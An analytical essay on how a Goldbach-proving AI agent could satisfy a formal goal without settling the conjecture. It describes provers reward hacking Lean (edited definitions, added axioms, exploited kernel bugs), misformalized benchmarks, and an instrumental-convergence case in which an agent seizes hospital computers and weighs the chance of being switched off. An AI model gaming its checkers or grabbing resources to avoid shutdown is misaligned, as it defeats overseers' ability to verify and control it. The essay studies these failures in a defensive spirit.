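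An agent could also manage the news by altering its memory. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that an agent should keep a belief that its earlier evidence supported even if its later evidence no longer does. One problem with an agent that doesn't do this is that it could manipulate its evidence to become more confident of welcome propositions that it can't control. A Goldbach agent without such a rule could delete its records of near-failures and become more confident of G.

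### Agents that prove theorems about themselves

Causal reasoning treats the agent's action as an event that mathematics knows nothing about. But if the agent is a program, its output is a mathematical fact in the same way as the value of 7 × 9, and other mathematical facts may depend on it. Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, built an agent on this idea. (Slepnev is the cousin_it who compared the Riemann hypothesis with humanity's volition.) The world is a program, world(), which runs the agent's program, agent(), and returns a utility. The agent can read the source code of both. It searches all proofs up to a fixed length for theorems of the form

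agent() = a implies world() = u

and then takes the action with the largest u it has found.

Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills two boxes according to what the agent will do. In his version, agent() returns 1 to take only the second box and 2 to take both. The first box always holds $1,000, and the second holds $1,000,000 only if agent() returns 1. Short proofs show that returning 1 implies a payoff of $1,000,000 and returning 2 implies a payoff of $1,000, so the agent returns 1.

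The trouble with "implies" is that a false statement implies anything, as with the $5 and $10 bills. Suppose the agent stays silent. Then "if the agent announces, Goldbach's conjecture is true" and "if the agent announces, Goldbach's conjecture is false" are both true, because the agent doesn't announce. Both are also theorems, since running the agent's program to the end and writing down the steps proves that it stays silent. If these theorems described consequences, announcing would make the conjecture both true and false.

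Slepnev's agent normally avoids this problem because a record of its whole run is longer than any proof it examines, so it won't find the empty theorems through such a record. Slepnev also argues more generally that if the agent found an empty theorem assigning a huge utility to some action, it would take that action. The premise would then be true, and the agent would have proved a falsehood from its axioms.

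If an agent's goal is for Goldbach's conjecture (G) to be true, its utility can't be computed by testing even numbers one by one, because a program that does this never finishes and returns 1 if G is true. A contributor to the discussion of the post proposed defining the utility by a logical theory instead, in which the agent can search for proofs. Suppose the search finds "agent() = announce implies G", and the agent announces. This theorem and the record of the agent's run together form a complete proof of G. The agent has found a roundabout proof of something that already followed from the axioms, but it hasn't made G true. If the axioms are consistent and neither prove nor refute G, the search finds no theorem linking any action to G or to its negation, and the agent takes the default action its programmer set.

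*Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) describes such agents as controlling a program that takes no inputs and whose code already determines its output. In Newcomb's problem, the payoff follows from what agent() returns, but nobody knows of a similar link between any agent's output and the truth of Goldbach's conjecture.

The protection also fails if the agent can't carry out the action it ranks first. Suppose a programmer adds a safety wrapper that replaces "announce" with "stay silent". A very short proof then shows that agent() never returns "announce". The search can find the vacuous theorem that announcing implies G and rank announcing first. The wrapper blocks the announcement, so no contradiction arises, and the agent stays silent however good its other options are.

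Replacing proofs with probabilities also causes a problem, which a comment under Slepnev's post describes. Suppose an agent gets 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for any other action. A faulty module assigns 99% probability to the statements that action 1 implies a payoff of 1 and that action 2 implies a payoff of 5, so the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, the first because the agent never took action 1, so counting how often the module is wrong would not reveal the fault.

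A sound method has to determine what would follow if the agent took an action that its source code makes logically impossible. Soares and Fallenstein call such conditionals counterpossibles and argue that an agent embedded in its environment needs a theory of them. They discuss two attempts at one, the first using graphical models and the second using proof search.

### Dai: preferences over program histories

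Wei Dai put mathematical preferences at the center of a decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). His agent is an algorithm S that receives an input X and has to return an output Y. Its programmer gives it a list of programs P₁, P₂, … that it cares about. If E₁ is the execution history of P₁, meaning everything that happens as P₁ runs, and likewise for the others, then a utility function U(E₁, E₂, …) scores all the histories together. The agent returns the Y that maximizes

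Σ_E P_Y(E) · U(E)

where E runs over possible lists of histories and P_Y(E) is the probability of E if S returns Y on input X. The physical universe enters as one more program, which runs S somewhere inside it. The approach came to have the name updateless decision theory. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines it as choosing the policy, a complete mapping from observations to actions, that looks best by the agent's prior beliefs.

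The Goldbach preference is easy to write in this form. Let P₁ be the Goldbach program from the busy beaver game, which halts only if the conjecture is false, and let U be 1 if P₁ never halts. The agent may have to consider a history that is impossible. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, allows for this by listing the histories that each program might produce, as far as the algorithm or its writers know. For P₁, these include running forever and halting at some enormous number.

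Dai accepts such preferences in the theory. He suggests that a general decision theory should by default cover all mathematical structures, partly because people may care about some of them directly. The agent would then "optimize" the parts of mathematics that depend logically on its decisions and that it can reason about. It can ignore any program that never runs S on its input and is logically independent of its output. P₁ seems to be such a program, so the Goldbach preference would have no effect. If the programmer also scores the history of the physical universe, for example for containing a written proof, the agent's decisions can affect the score.

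Whether the agent would recognize P₁ as irrelevant depends on P_Y, which Dai leaves to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that nobody has specified, and he calls logical uncertainty an open problem. A commenter on Slepnev's post argues that the idea can't work, because proving anything about the agent would require assumptions about the subroutine that human mathematical intuition doesn't satisfy. Nate Soares recalled, in a remark quoted on LessWrong, that Dai was holding out for a method based on "evidential-style conditioning on a logically uncertain distribution". If P_Y(G) is simply P(G | S returns Y), the 0.996 can reappear. The theory can express the preference, but it doesn't yet determine whether the agent will lie about it.

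Dai also names the open problem of faithfully translating preferences about the physical universe into preferences about a program. A preference about a written proof needs this translation, for the same reasons as in the world version of the goal, but a preference that Goldbach's conjecture be true does not.

### Demski: values on events

Abram Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, objects to defining utility on complete worlds. He argues against the view that a world is a full physical configuration of the universe, that utility is a function of worlds, and that a program can compute this function to any desired accuracy.

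Requiring utility functions to be computable rules out some simple preferences. In one of Demski's examples, an agent gets 10 if it ever pushes a button and −10 if it never does. A program that reads the history day by day can return 10 when it reaches the push, but if the push never comes, it never returns a value. A preference that Goldbach's conjecture be true has the same problem if each world contains a list of test results for every even number, because a program can find a counterexample by reading the list but can't confirm that there is none.

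As a function of purely physical worlds, "1 if G is true" is constant, so either the program that always prints 1 or the program that always prints 0 computes it. Nobody knows which one does. An agent with this utility function may therefore have a computable goal that it can't evaluate.

Demski's alternative, which he takes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, assigns a value V directly to events, meaning anything the agent can think about. There need not be any complete worlds underneath. The values have to fit together, so for two events A and B that can't both happen,

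P(A or B) · V(A or B) = P(A) · V(A) + P(B) · V(B)

In Jeffrey's framework, the programmer can set V(G) = 1 and V(not G) = 0 without saying how to compute either value from a description of the universe. But Jeffrey's rule then determines the value of announcing G. Announcing G while it is true has probability 0.270 and value 1, and announcing it while it is false has probability 0.001 and value 0, so V(announcing) is 0.270 / 0.271, or 0.996. Jeffrey's values are conditional expectations, and an agent that picks its actions by them is an evidential agent. The framework is a convenient way to state the preference, but it does not prevent the false announcement.

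Demski uses logical induction to handle logical uncertainty, which lets an agent revise its expectations in any way that doesn't make them too easy to exploit with a series of bets. He grants that this doesn't guarantee correct beliefs in the long run about questions such as whether a given program ever halts. In a harder version of the button problem, the agent could put off pushing the button forever while still believing that it would push it someday.

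In her review of Demski's post, Vanessa Kosoy agrees that an agent's goals shouldn't depend on the details of physics, but finds the case against utility functions weak. She asks in what language the agent states its events and how it updates their values. She also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and she gives a counterexample to the claim that values on events are easy to compute. In her example, a computer picks a random program at the start and pushes the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. Such histories are easy to generate, but the probability that the button is ever pushed is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute to arbitrary accuracy. In reply to another reader, Demski conceded that he had set up "a false dichotomy for illustration" by bundling computability with the rest of the view he attacked.

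### Kosoy and Appel: values on computations that get run

Kosoy's own answer keeps utility functions but writes them as loss functions, where lower is better. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021), the loss depends on computations and on which of them the physical universe carries out. Infra-Bayesianism, an earlier theory, deals with agents that can't assume the true environment is among those they consider, as Kosoy explained on AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). Such an agent holds a set of probability distributions and minimizes its expected loss under the worst of them.

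The loss is a function L(γ, α), where γ is a complete list of results for all the computations under consideration and α is the set of lists compatible with what physically happens. The universe runs a computation if every list in α gives the same result for that computation. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) illustrates this with 7 × 9. If α includes one list with 16 as the answer and another with 42, then nothing in the universe depends on the product. Nobody has worked it out, on a calculator or in their head, and nobody has laid out 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

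A programmer could assign low loss to universes in which Check(s, G) runs on some text s and returns 1. This definition doesn't mention paper, ink or screens. A warehouse of unchecked texts wouldn't lower the loss, and neither would a lamp wired to stay green, because nothing in either depends on which texts pass.

A preference that G be true fits less well. A search for a counterexample never halts if G is true, yet each list γ must still assign it a result. The 2025 post notes that these results are meaningless but harmless, because nothing physical could contradict them. The programmer can instead use a finite question, such as whether any even number below 10³⁰ fails. Under the theory, an agent cannot be confident of a result that no physical process has computed. If nothing in the universe depends on the answer, both answers remain possible, and the worst case is equally bad whether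 the agent falsely announces "proved" or stays silent.

In the original theory, this came with a restriction called the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations in the universe can never increase the loss. A programmer can reward running Check but can't penalize a detailed simulation of a person in pain. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, its own death must be the worst outcome and extra copies of itself always help. Kosoy and Appel admit that human preferences seem to violate the principle. They favored the explanation that humans aren't perfect physicalists, but also considered that the formalism might be wrong or that people should accept its odd consequences. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to it.

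The 2025 post drops the principle. It changes the step that uses a joint belief about mathematics and physics to infer which computations the universe runs. The original step could never rule out that the universe runs all of them. The new step can conclude that the universe doesn't run some of them, so a loss function can penalize a computation.

Under the new definition, making a belief more precise can add possibilities, which it should never do. An agent that knows nothing about mathematics or physics confidently concludes that the two are unconnected, and learning one mathematical fact can then restore a connection. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes the missing link to learning theory as the biggest remaining gap. No one has yet proved that a physicalist agent learns to do well by its own loss function, and according to the post, any such guarantee would probably require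 further assumptions, such as an uncorrupted memory.

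## Can a proof pass the checker and still not settle the conjecture?

Instead of scoring the truth of Goldbach's conjecture, a programmer can score whether a text passes a proof checker. But an accepted text settles the conjecture only if three conditions hold. The formal statement must express the conjecture correctly. The axioms must prove only true statements. And the software must accept only formal proofs, so that it agrees with the mathematical function Check(s, G) on every text the agent might submit.

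An agent that maximizes the chance of acceptance gets a utility of 1 even when one of these conditions fails, so it has a reason to look for a failure whenever that takes less work than finding a proof. Finding a real proof takes more work as conjectures get harder, while finding a contradiction in the axioms or a fault in the software takes about the same work for every conjecture, because either can work for any statement. Suppose an agent has a month of computing time, in which it has a 3% chance of proving Goldbach's conjecture and a 10% chance of finding a fault in the checker. It will look for the fault. If its task is a textbook exercise that it can prove in a minute, it will prove it. But 50,000 such exercises would take it five weeks, so if it can count on finding a fault within a week, looking for the fault is again quicker.

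### When the formal statement is not the conjecture

A misformalization is a formal statement that doesn't mean the same thing as the informal conjecture. Lean makes some of these mistakes easy because it gives every arithmetic expression a value, even where mathematicians leave it undefined. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) lists several of these conventions. Lean defines 2/0 and the square root of −1 as 0. In its natural numbers, 2 − 3 is also 0, and division drops the remainder, so 1/2 is 0.

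With that last convention, a careless formalizer could turn the Riemann hypothesis into a false statement. Lagarias's version requires σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + exp(Hₙ) · ln(Hₙ) for every n ≥ 1. If the formalizer writes the fractions in Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n as divisions of natural numbers, every term after the first is 0, so Hₙ is 1 for every n. Since ln(1) = 0, the right side is always 1, and the inequality fails at n = 2, where the left side is 3. The utility functions for Goldbach's conjecture gave 1 for a proof of either the statement or its negation. A similar function for this faulty version of the Riemann hypothesis would give the agent 1 for the simple calculation at n = 2, which doesn't settle the actual hypothesis.

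Ammanamanchi and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in FormalMath, a collection of 5,560 problems for testing provers. One problem concerns the set M of numbers a² + 1 and the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. Every member of M belongs to N. In the Lean version, though, b² − 4b can't go below 0, so b = 1, 2 and 3 all give 5 instead of 2, 1 and 2. As a result, 2 belongs to M but not to N, so the formal statement is false.

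Other slips make a statement trivially true. A problem in the benchmark CombiBench concerns an infinite word that repeats itself with smallest period N. An early formal version required that no number below N be a period. But 0 is below N and always counts as a period, because shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged. No word could meet the hypotheses, so the statement was true whatever its conclusion. A third kind of slip drops part of the question. An olympiad problem from 1983 asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases when equality holds, but a common Lean version states only the inequality.

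To find out how common such defects are, Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five widely used benchmarks, 10,318 problems in all. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, they also produced a certificate that another program can verify, such as a counterexample or a proof that the hypotheses contradict each other. These figures aren't error rates, because several versions are copies of one another and many warnings are false alarms. They also leave out statements that are provable but don't express the intended problem, since no certificate exists for that kind of error.

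Many of the certified defects make a statement false and therefore impossible to prove. The same audit corrected by hand 20 defective problems that two provers had failed completely. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B then solved 3 of them and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2. Weakened statements are easier to prove, and provers' pass rates fell on a corrected version of the benchmark ProofNet. An agent that earns its utility from accepted proofs benefits from weakened statements, and if accepted disproofs also count, it benefits from false ones as well.

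At least one open problem has a formal proof that passes the checker without settling the intended conjecture. Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, which volunteers have been collecting and formalizing. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, Aristotle, a prover made by the company Harmonic, solved Problem 124 on its own, but the formal statement was weaker than what Erdős intended. Nobody noticed until the system produced a trivial proof. Aristotle didn't need to look for a loophole, because a prover that receives only the formal statement can't tell an easy conjecture from a hard one that somebody wrote down wrongly. Problem 480 was also formalized incorrectly, with m ≠ 0 where the text said n ≠ 0.

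An agent that also writes the formal statement can pass the checker without settling the conjecture much more easily, because it can choose what it has to prove. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, by Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), gives a simple example. A prover asked to find all real x with x² = 4 can fill in "the set of all x with x² = 4" as the answer, and Lean accepts it. The paper reports that provers learn this shortcut during training, and that trainers need a reference answer or a restriction on the answer's form to prevent it.

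Lin and colleagues also devised a way to catch some misformalizations. If a problem has exactly one answer but Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the formal statement must be wrong. In their example, children share 12 candies and each gets 4, so there are 3 children. The formal version asked only for a number that divides 12, and Lean accepted both 3 and 6. On school and competition problems, the test flagged at least 6.1% of the statements written by programs that translate mathematics into Lean. For statements written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, it flagged 1.8%. Both figures are lower bounds on the share of wrong statements, because a wrong statement can easily have only one provable answer. The method can't check a formalization of Goldbach's conjecture, because the conjecture doesn't ask for a number.

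How easily an agent can pass the checker by proving a weaker statement depends on who reads the formal statement. A formal version of Goldbach's conjecture takes a line or two and uses only addition, evenness and primality, so many readers could notice an error. The original form of the Riemann hypothesis relies on a library's definition of the zeta function and everything that definition builds on, so there is more to check. If the agent drafts the statement and a hurried person approves it, looking for a weaker statement that reads like the conjecture could take far less effort than working on the conjecture itself.

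### When the axioms prove too much

If the axioms prove both a statement A and its negation, they prove every statement. From A, a standard rule gives "A or G" for any statement G. Since the axioms also prove the negation of A, G follows. The same steps prove the negation of G. Gottlob Frege unknowingly built such a system in the 1890s, and Bertrand Russell found the contradiction in 1901.

Lean's usual foundation has a few standard axioms, and nobody knows of a contradiction in it. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system this strong can't prove its own consistency, so an agent can't rule out a contradiction with a proof from the same foundation. It still has little reason to expect one, because mathematicians have worked with equivalent assumptions for about a century. Searching for a contradiction makes sense only if the agent thinks it is even less likely to find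 an ordinary proof, meaning one that doesn't rely on a contradiction. It might think so because it suspects that the conjecture is true but independent of the axioms. In that case no ordinary proof exists, and the agent could get a proof past a perfectly implemented checker only by finding a contradiction.

Consistency isn't always enough. If consistent axioms prove Goldbach's conjecture, it is true, but if they disprove it, it may still be true. For example, if the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent, they remain so when we add the axiom "these axioms lead to a contradiction", yet the enlarged system proves that a derivation of a contradiction exists when there is none. Axioms of this sort could likewise disprove Goldbach's conjecture even if it is true. The programmer can guard against this by scoring only disproofs that name a counterexample, which a short program can then test,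 unless the number is too large to write down or test.

In practice, it is much easier to get bad axioms by adding them. A Lean file can declare any statement to be an axiom, and a prover can then cite it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found 199 uses of declared axioms or placeholders for missing proofs in ProverBench, a benchmark of 325 problems. If one of the axioms is the theorem to be proved, the prover can complete the task with a one-word citation. The placeholder, a command called "sorry", has a similar effect because Lean treats the unproved statement as established for the rest of the file.

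A reader can easily detect a proof that relies on axioms beyond Lean's standard ones, because Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. An agent will therefore try adding an axiom only when the judge doesn't check that list. The list doesn't show contradictory hypotheses in the theorem's statement, like those in the CombiBench problem.

### Provers trained against Lean

The third condition concerns software. Lean's front end reads what the user wrote, runs helper programs called tactics that fill in steps, and produces a fully detailed formal proof, which the kernel then checks. A trainer who rewards a prover whenever Lean raises no error is relying on the front end as well as the kernel.

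DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 2025 prover from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was trained partly by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a reward. It earned the reward when Lean accepted its proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three of the prover's claimed proofs depended on a bug in older versions of Lean. One was for a problem from the olympiad benchmark miniF2F, and two were for problems from PutnamBench, which is drawn from an American university competition. The bug let an unfinished proof through Lean's front end without the usual warning, and the theorem never reached the kernel. Lean's developers have since fixed it. The researchers conclude from cases like this that "RL-trained provers will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward", though three proofs are too few to support a claim about every loophole.

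A later study, *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026), gives a better idea of how often this happens. Vamshi and Yang ran the smaller, 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek prover on PutnamBench and listed the axioms behind every proof that Lean accepted. The list exposed 4 false successes with 32 attempts per problem and 8 with 128, all of which had passed the usual search for the word "sorry". When they let the prover explore a tree of proof plans and used Lean's verdicts to decide where to look next, the numbers rose to 11 and 19. *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, a paper on another prover, lists a score from an outside source of 1.4% for the same model at 32 attempts, or about nine problems, so even four false successes would be a large share of such a result.

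Vamshi and Yang don't conclude from their counts that a search guided by Lean's results drifts toward whatever Lean wrongly accepts, although one would expect it to. The prover itself was fixed, so the extra attempts may simply have given an existing tendency more chances to appear.

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026), from the Chinese technology company Meituan, describes a prover with 560 billion parameters that began exploiting gaps in its checker during training. Around the 80th training step, the share of accepted proofs rose suddenly, and the team investigated. Its software had checked that Lean raised no error and that the target theorem still had its original wording, but the prover could edit everything around the theorem. Such a prover could leave the words "sum of two primes" alone and change the definition of "prime" earlier in the file. The team also mentions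 altered conditions and axioms that the model made up.

The team wrote a stricter check, which breaks the whole file down into its grammatical parts and compares them with the original statement. It then resumed training from step 80 with this check in the reward. It compared the cheating model (after 100 steps) with the retrained model (after 96) by having both write proofs for 1,024 of the training problems.

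| Proofs that pass, out of 1,024 | Cheating model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Lean raises no error | 1,003 | 715 |
| The target theorem is also unchanged | 999 | 702 |
| The stricter check also finds no cheating | 286 | 499 |

The cheating model was far ahead of the retrained one until a stricter check rejected 713 of its 999 accepted proofs (71%). That left it with 213 fewer valid proofs than the retrained model, because cheating had displaced real work. Training favors cheating when it works on almost every problem, since it then earns more reward than honest proving that works on half of them.

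Retraining reduced the cheating but didn't end it. The stricter check still rejected 203 of the retrained model's 702 proofs, or 29%. The other 499 passed, but the team designed the check after seeing particular cheats, so it may miss others. The team discovered the cheating because the pass rate jumped suddenly, and they might not have noticed a prover whose cheating spread slowly.

### Faults in the kernel

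None of these provers had to make the kernel accept an invalid proof. In July 2026, people working with AI models found ways to do that too. Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July for a fault that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), a hostile program could use the fault to get any theorem accepted, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. A program running there could already cheat in more direct ways.

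The next, more serious case involved the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar, who works on proof checkers, published a Lean disproof of the conjecture that contained no placeholders. He had produced it with AI assistance, as a demonstration.

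*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, reproduces long passages from a postmortem of the case by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean. In Lean every expression has a type, such as "natural number" or "proof of G", and checking a proof means checking types. The kernel skipped this check for one part of a certain kind of definition, so an expression of the wrong type could get through, and a file could then use it to prove anything. The front end does check that part, so only someone who sent the definition straight to the kernel could trigger the bug.

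On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of "False", a statement that can never hold, and reported it. De Moura's team pushed a fix one hour later. The Collatz conjecture suited such a file because a disproof of it may offer nothing to test. It would be easy to confirm that a starting number eventually falls into a different loop, but no finite calculation could show that one grows forever and never comes back to 1.

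Kumar's file shows that a person with an AI model can build an accepted proof of a false statement, but not that a prover would do this on its own to earn a reward. The file also matters for the safest version of the Goldbach goal, which scored the agent's output with Check(s, G). Nobody can tamper with a mathematical function, but the programmer still has to write it down, and the natural way is to copy the code of a real checker. If she had copied Lean's kernel on 25 July, her utility function would have contained the fault. An agent could then have received a utility of 1 for any statement by printing a text, without touching any machine outside its box.

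Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presents a "proof" of a few lines, which the security company found in September through an experiment in reviewing code with GPT-5.6. The theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s with very advanced methods, and Anthropic had recently announced a formal proof of 13 million lines. The fault in the short "proof" was outside Lean's kernel. Lean lets users settle some claims by running compiled code and trusting the answer. For one text-handling function, the compiled code gave a different result from the function's logical definition, and the two results together produced a contradiction.

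The Fermat case is as much a problem of axioms as of software, because trusting compiled code adds an axiom to the proof, and in this case the axiom was false. Lean's list of the axioms a proof uses includes the extra one, so anyone who asked for the list would have had a reason to doubt the proof.

### Does a second checker help?

Lean's defenders can reply that all of these were errors in programs. De Moura's postmortem describes the Collatz fault as a mistake in the implementation, not in the theory behind Lean. Other proof assistants have had such faults too, and *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post about the Collatz file, mentions the long-established Isabelle among them. The repairs were also fast. The kernel fault was fixed an hour after it was reported. In the Fermat case, the developers fixed the more dangerous part within about three hours and the rest in five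 days.

Repair times are measured from the report, though, and the faults existed before then. The fault that Trail of Bits found affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. An agent could have used it at any time before somebody else noticed. The programmer can run an old proof through a repaired checker, so a false proof needn't fool her forever. But by then, a utility function that scores acceptance at a given moment will already have counted the false proof as a success, and a training run will already have rewarded it.

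Stricter tools can prevent some of these problems. A thread in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* discusses a judge that would compare a submitted proof against a trusted copy of the theorem and check that no new definition or helper program had changed the theorem's meaning. The suggested uses include grading students, paying bounties and evaluating AI agents. The Lean community has since released such a tool, called comparator, which also allows only a conservative set of axioms. It is designed to stop problems like the edited surroundings in Meituan's training run and the extra axiom in the Fermat case. It would not have stopped the Collatz file, because it relies on the kernel, as the release notes for the July repair acknowledge (Lean, 2026).

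The remaining option is to check the proof with independent kernels. Slides from Lean (2026) list the official kernel, written in C++, along with nanoda and nanobruijn in Rust and lean4lean in Lean itself. The idea is that if one kernel accepts a proof and another rejects it, at least one of them has a fault that nobody would have caught by running it alone.

The Collatz file also passed a version of nanoda that was about a week old. That version didn't have the official kernel's bug, but it had an unrelated one, which Jeremy Chen had reported and the developers had already fixed. Kumar's file passed both checkers because it contained an expression that the official kernel failed to inspect and the old nanoda wrongly accepted. According to the postmortem, Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

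A second checker greatly reduces the risk from accidental errors. If each of two checkers wrongly accepts one text in a million, and their errors are independent, both accept the same bad text only once in a trillion. Those odds don't apply to an agent that searches for errors. It can look for a fault in the first checker, then for one in the second, and then try to exploit both in a single file. The effort of these steps roughly adds up, whereas the probabilities of accidental errors multiply. The two faults can't always be combined, but they could be here because the official kernel ignored a whole expression, so Kumar could fill it with whatever nanoda would accept.

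Checkers can also be less independent than their number suggests. Lean4lean had the same fault as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* records another fault, in how the official kernel stored earlier comparisons, that also let "False" through. Versions from 4.28.0 to 4.33.0 were among those affected, but kernels that worked out the relevant rules for themselves rejected the file. Later Lean release notes also mention faults that get past comparator unless the user runs an outside checker such as nanoda as well.

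De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works if both programs are up to date. The evidence supports this for July 2026, since the current version of nanoda no longer had the fault that Kumar's file relied on. The support is weaker for an agent that finds faults faster than people report them, because an up-to-date program is free only of reported faults. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the kernel repair, suggested that the two discoveries came so close together because AI models had recently become strong enough to make them.

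### Why no checker can test the statement

Even if every kernel were perfect, Check(s, G) would receive only the proof and the formal statement, so no improvement to the checker could reveal that G is the wrong statement. Comparator takes a trusted copy of the theorem as a third input, but that copy is also a formal text that someone must have written correctly.

Formal methods can still provide evidence about whether a statement is faithful. A formalizer can prove small facts about the definitions, for example that 7 counts as prime and 9 doesn't. She can search for counterexamples among small numbers, which would have exposed the faulty version of the Riemann hypothesis at n = 2. She can also write the conjecture in two different ways and try to prove the two versions equivalent. If one is trivial by mistake and the other is faithful, proving them equivalent will be as hard as settling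 the conjecture, and she will probably get stuck. None of these tests helps if the same misunderstanding affects everything she writes.

Language models can compare a formal statement with the original prose, but so far they don't do it reliably. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to check 92 problems with known labels for six types of error. It caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. It did worst on false claims in the original problem and on translations that misrepresented the problem. Stronger models have since been released and may do better.

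A prover can also end up optimizing to pass a language model judge. Meituan's prover writes formal statements as well as proofs, and the team uses a language model to filter out unfaithful statements. With access to its tools, the prover reached 100% on the miniF2F test problems in up to eight tries. But the evaluation used the same two kinds of check that the prover had as tools, a Lean syntax check and a language model's judgment of faithfulness. A prover that can revise a statement until the judge accepts it will score well with that judge even if the statement is unfaithful.

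People therefore have to read the statement, and how much they must read doesn't depend on the length of the proof. Nobody will read 13 million lines about Fermat's Last Theorem, but the theorem fits on one line and uses only addition, powers and inequality. Someone who knows Lean can check that line and the definitions behind it in an afternoon. A goal that concerns newer mathematics may rest on hundreds of definitions, some of which the agent may have written, and any of them could make the formal statement differ from the intended one.

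## Why would an agent that wants only a proof acquire resources?

Suppose the programmer has made none of these mistakes, so the agent gets a utility of 1 only if somebody writes down a real proof of Goldbach's conjecture. It might still take over other people's computers to get one. The argument that it would has four premises:

- The agent takes whichever action makes a written proof most probable. (With a utility of 0 or 1, expected utility is the same thing as this probability.)
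- More computation makes a proof more probable.
- The agent can obtain more computation than its owner gave it.
- Nothing in the utility function counts against obtaining it.

An agent that only wants a proof would take the computers because they help it find one. It doesn't have to be greedy or hostile. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes Steven Pinker's complaint that stories of machines taking over the world "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Pinker is right that being intelligent is different from wanting to dominate, but none of the premises involves such a desire.

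The general form of the argument comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. He claimed that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", including one to acquire resources. He defined drives as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His standard example, worked through in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot that wants to win as many chess games as possible against good players. It needs computers to run its algorithms and money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it can't win games while unplugged.

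Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, makes a similar claim, which he calls the instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals. He avoids the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge. People fill out tax returns to stay out of trouble, without any urge to do so. He uses the term "infrastructure profusion" for the disaster that instrumental convergence could lead to. The EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode* describes it as turning large parts of the accessible universe into infrastructure for some goal, at the cost of humanity's long-term potential. Minsky's Riemann hypothesis machine is a standard example.

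An agent that wants only a proof has no use for matter except to build computers, whereas one that makes paperclips has to divide its metal between computers and paperclips. *Computronium* (JoshuaFox, 2012), an entry on matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, makes this point. It adds that the argument works only if extra computing power helps with the goal and building it doesn't take away time or effort that would help more.

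### What a small gain in probability is worth

Suppose the agent has a 0.99 chance of finding a proof on its owner's machines, and a 0.999 chance if it also takes over the computers of every hospital in the country. Taking them raises its expected utility by 0.009, and U doesn't count harm to patients, so the agent takes them. It would do the same for a gain of one in a billion. If a proof is worth $1 million to the programmer, the extra 0.009 is worth $9,000 to her. She would never accept harm to patients for that amount, but she didn't specify how the agent should weigh that harm against a proof.

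Harm can still matter to the agent indirectly, because people may notice the takeover and switch the agent off. Let r be the probability that they do, and assume that the agent then produces no proof. Taking the computers gives an expected utility of (1 − r) · 0.999, which is higher than 0.99 only if r is below about 0.9%. An agent that people can easily stop will therefore leave the hospitals alone. On a harder conjecture, it would accept a much higher risk of being switched off. If the extra computers raise its chance of finding a proof from 0.03 to 0.05, seizing them raises its expected utility as long as r is below 40%.

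How much the extra computers help depends on how the agent searches. If it tries every text in order of length, using an alphabet of 50 symbols, each additional character requires 50 times as much computation. With 10²⁰ times as much hardware, it would reach texts only about 12 characters longer. Turning the Earth into computers would be almost useless to such an agent, but it would still prefer the small gain to none if U includes no penalty for using resources.

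An agent that can improve its search method may still have reason to acquire other people's hardware. Omohundro expects a rational system to divide its effort so that the last unit spent on each part of the work contributes equally. It would improve its algorithms until acquiring hardware became a better use of its effort. A better algorithm often makes extra hardware more valuable, because it gets more out of every processor.

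### After the proof

The agent may keep going after it has a proof, even though U can't go above 1, because it can't be completely certain that it has one. A stray particle may have flipped a bit in its memory, the agent may have misread the checker's output, or its copy of Check may have a fault like the ones in Lean's kernel.
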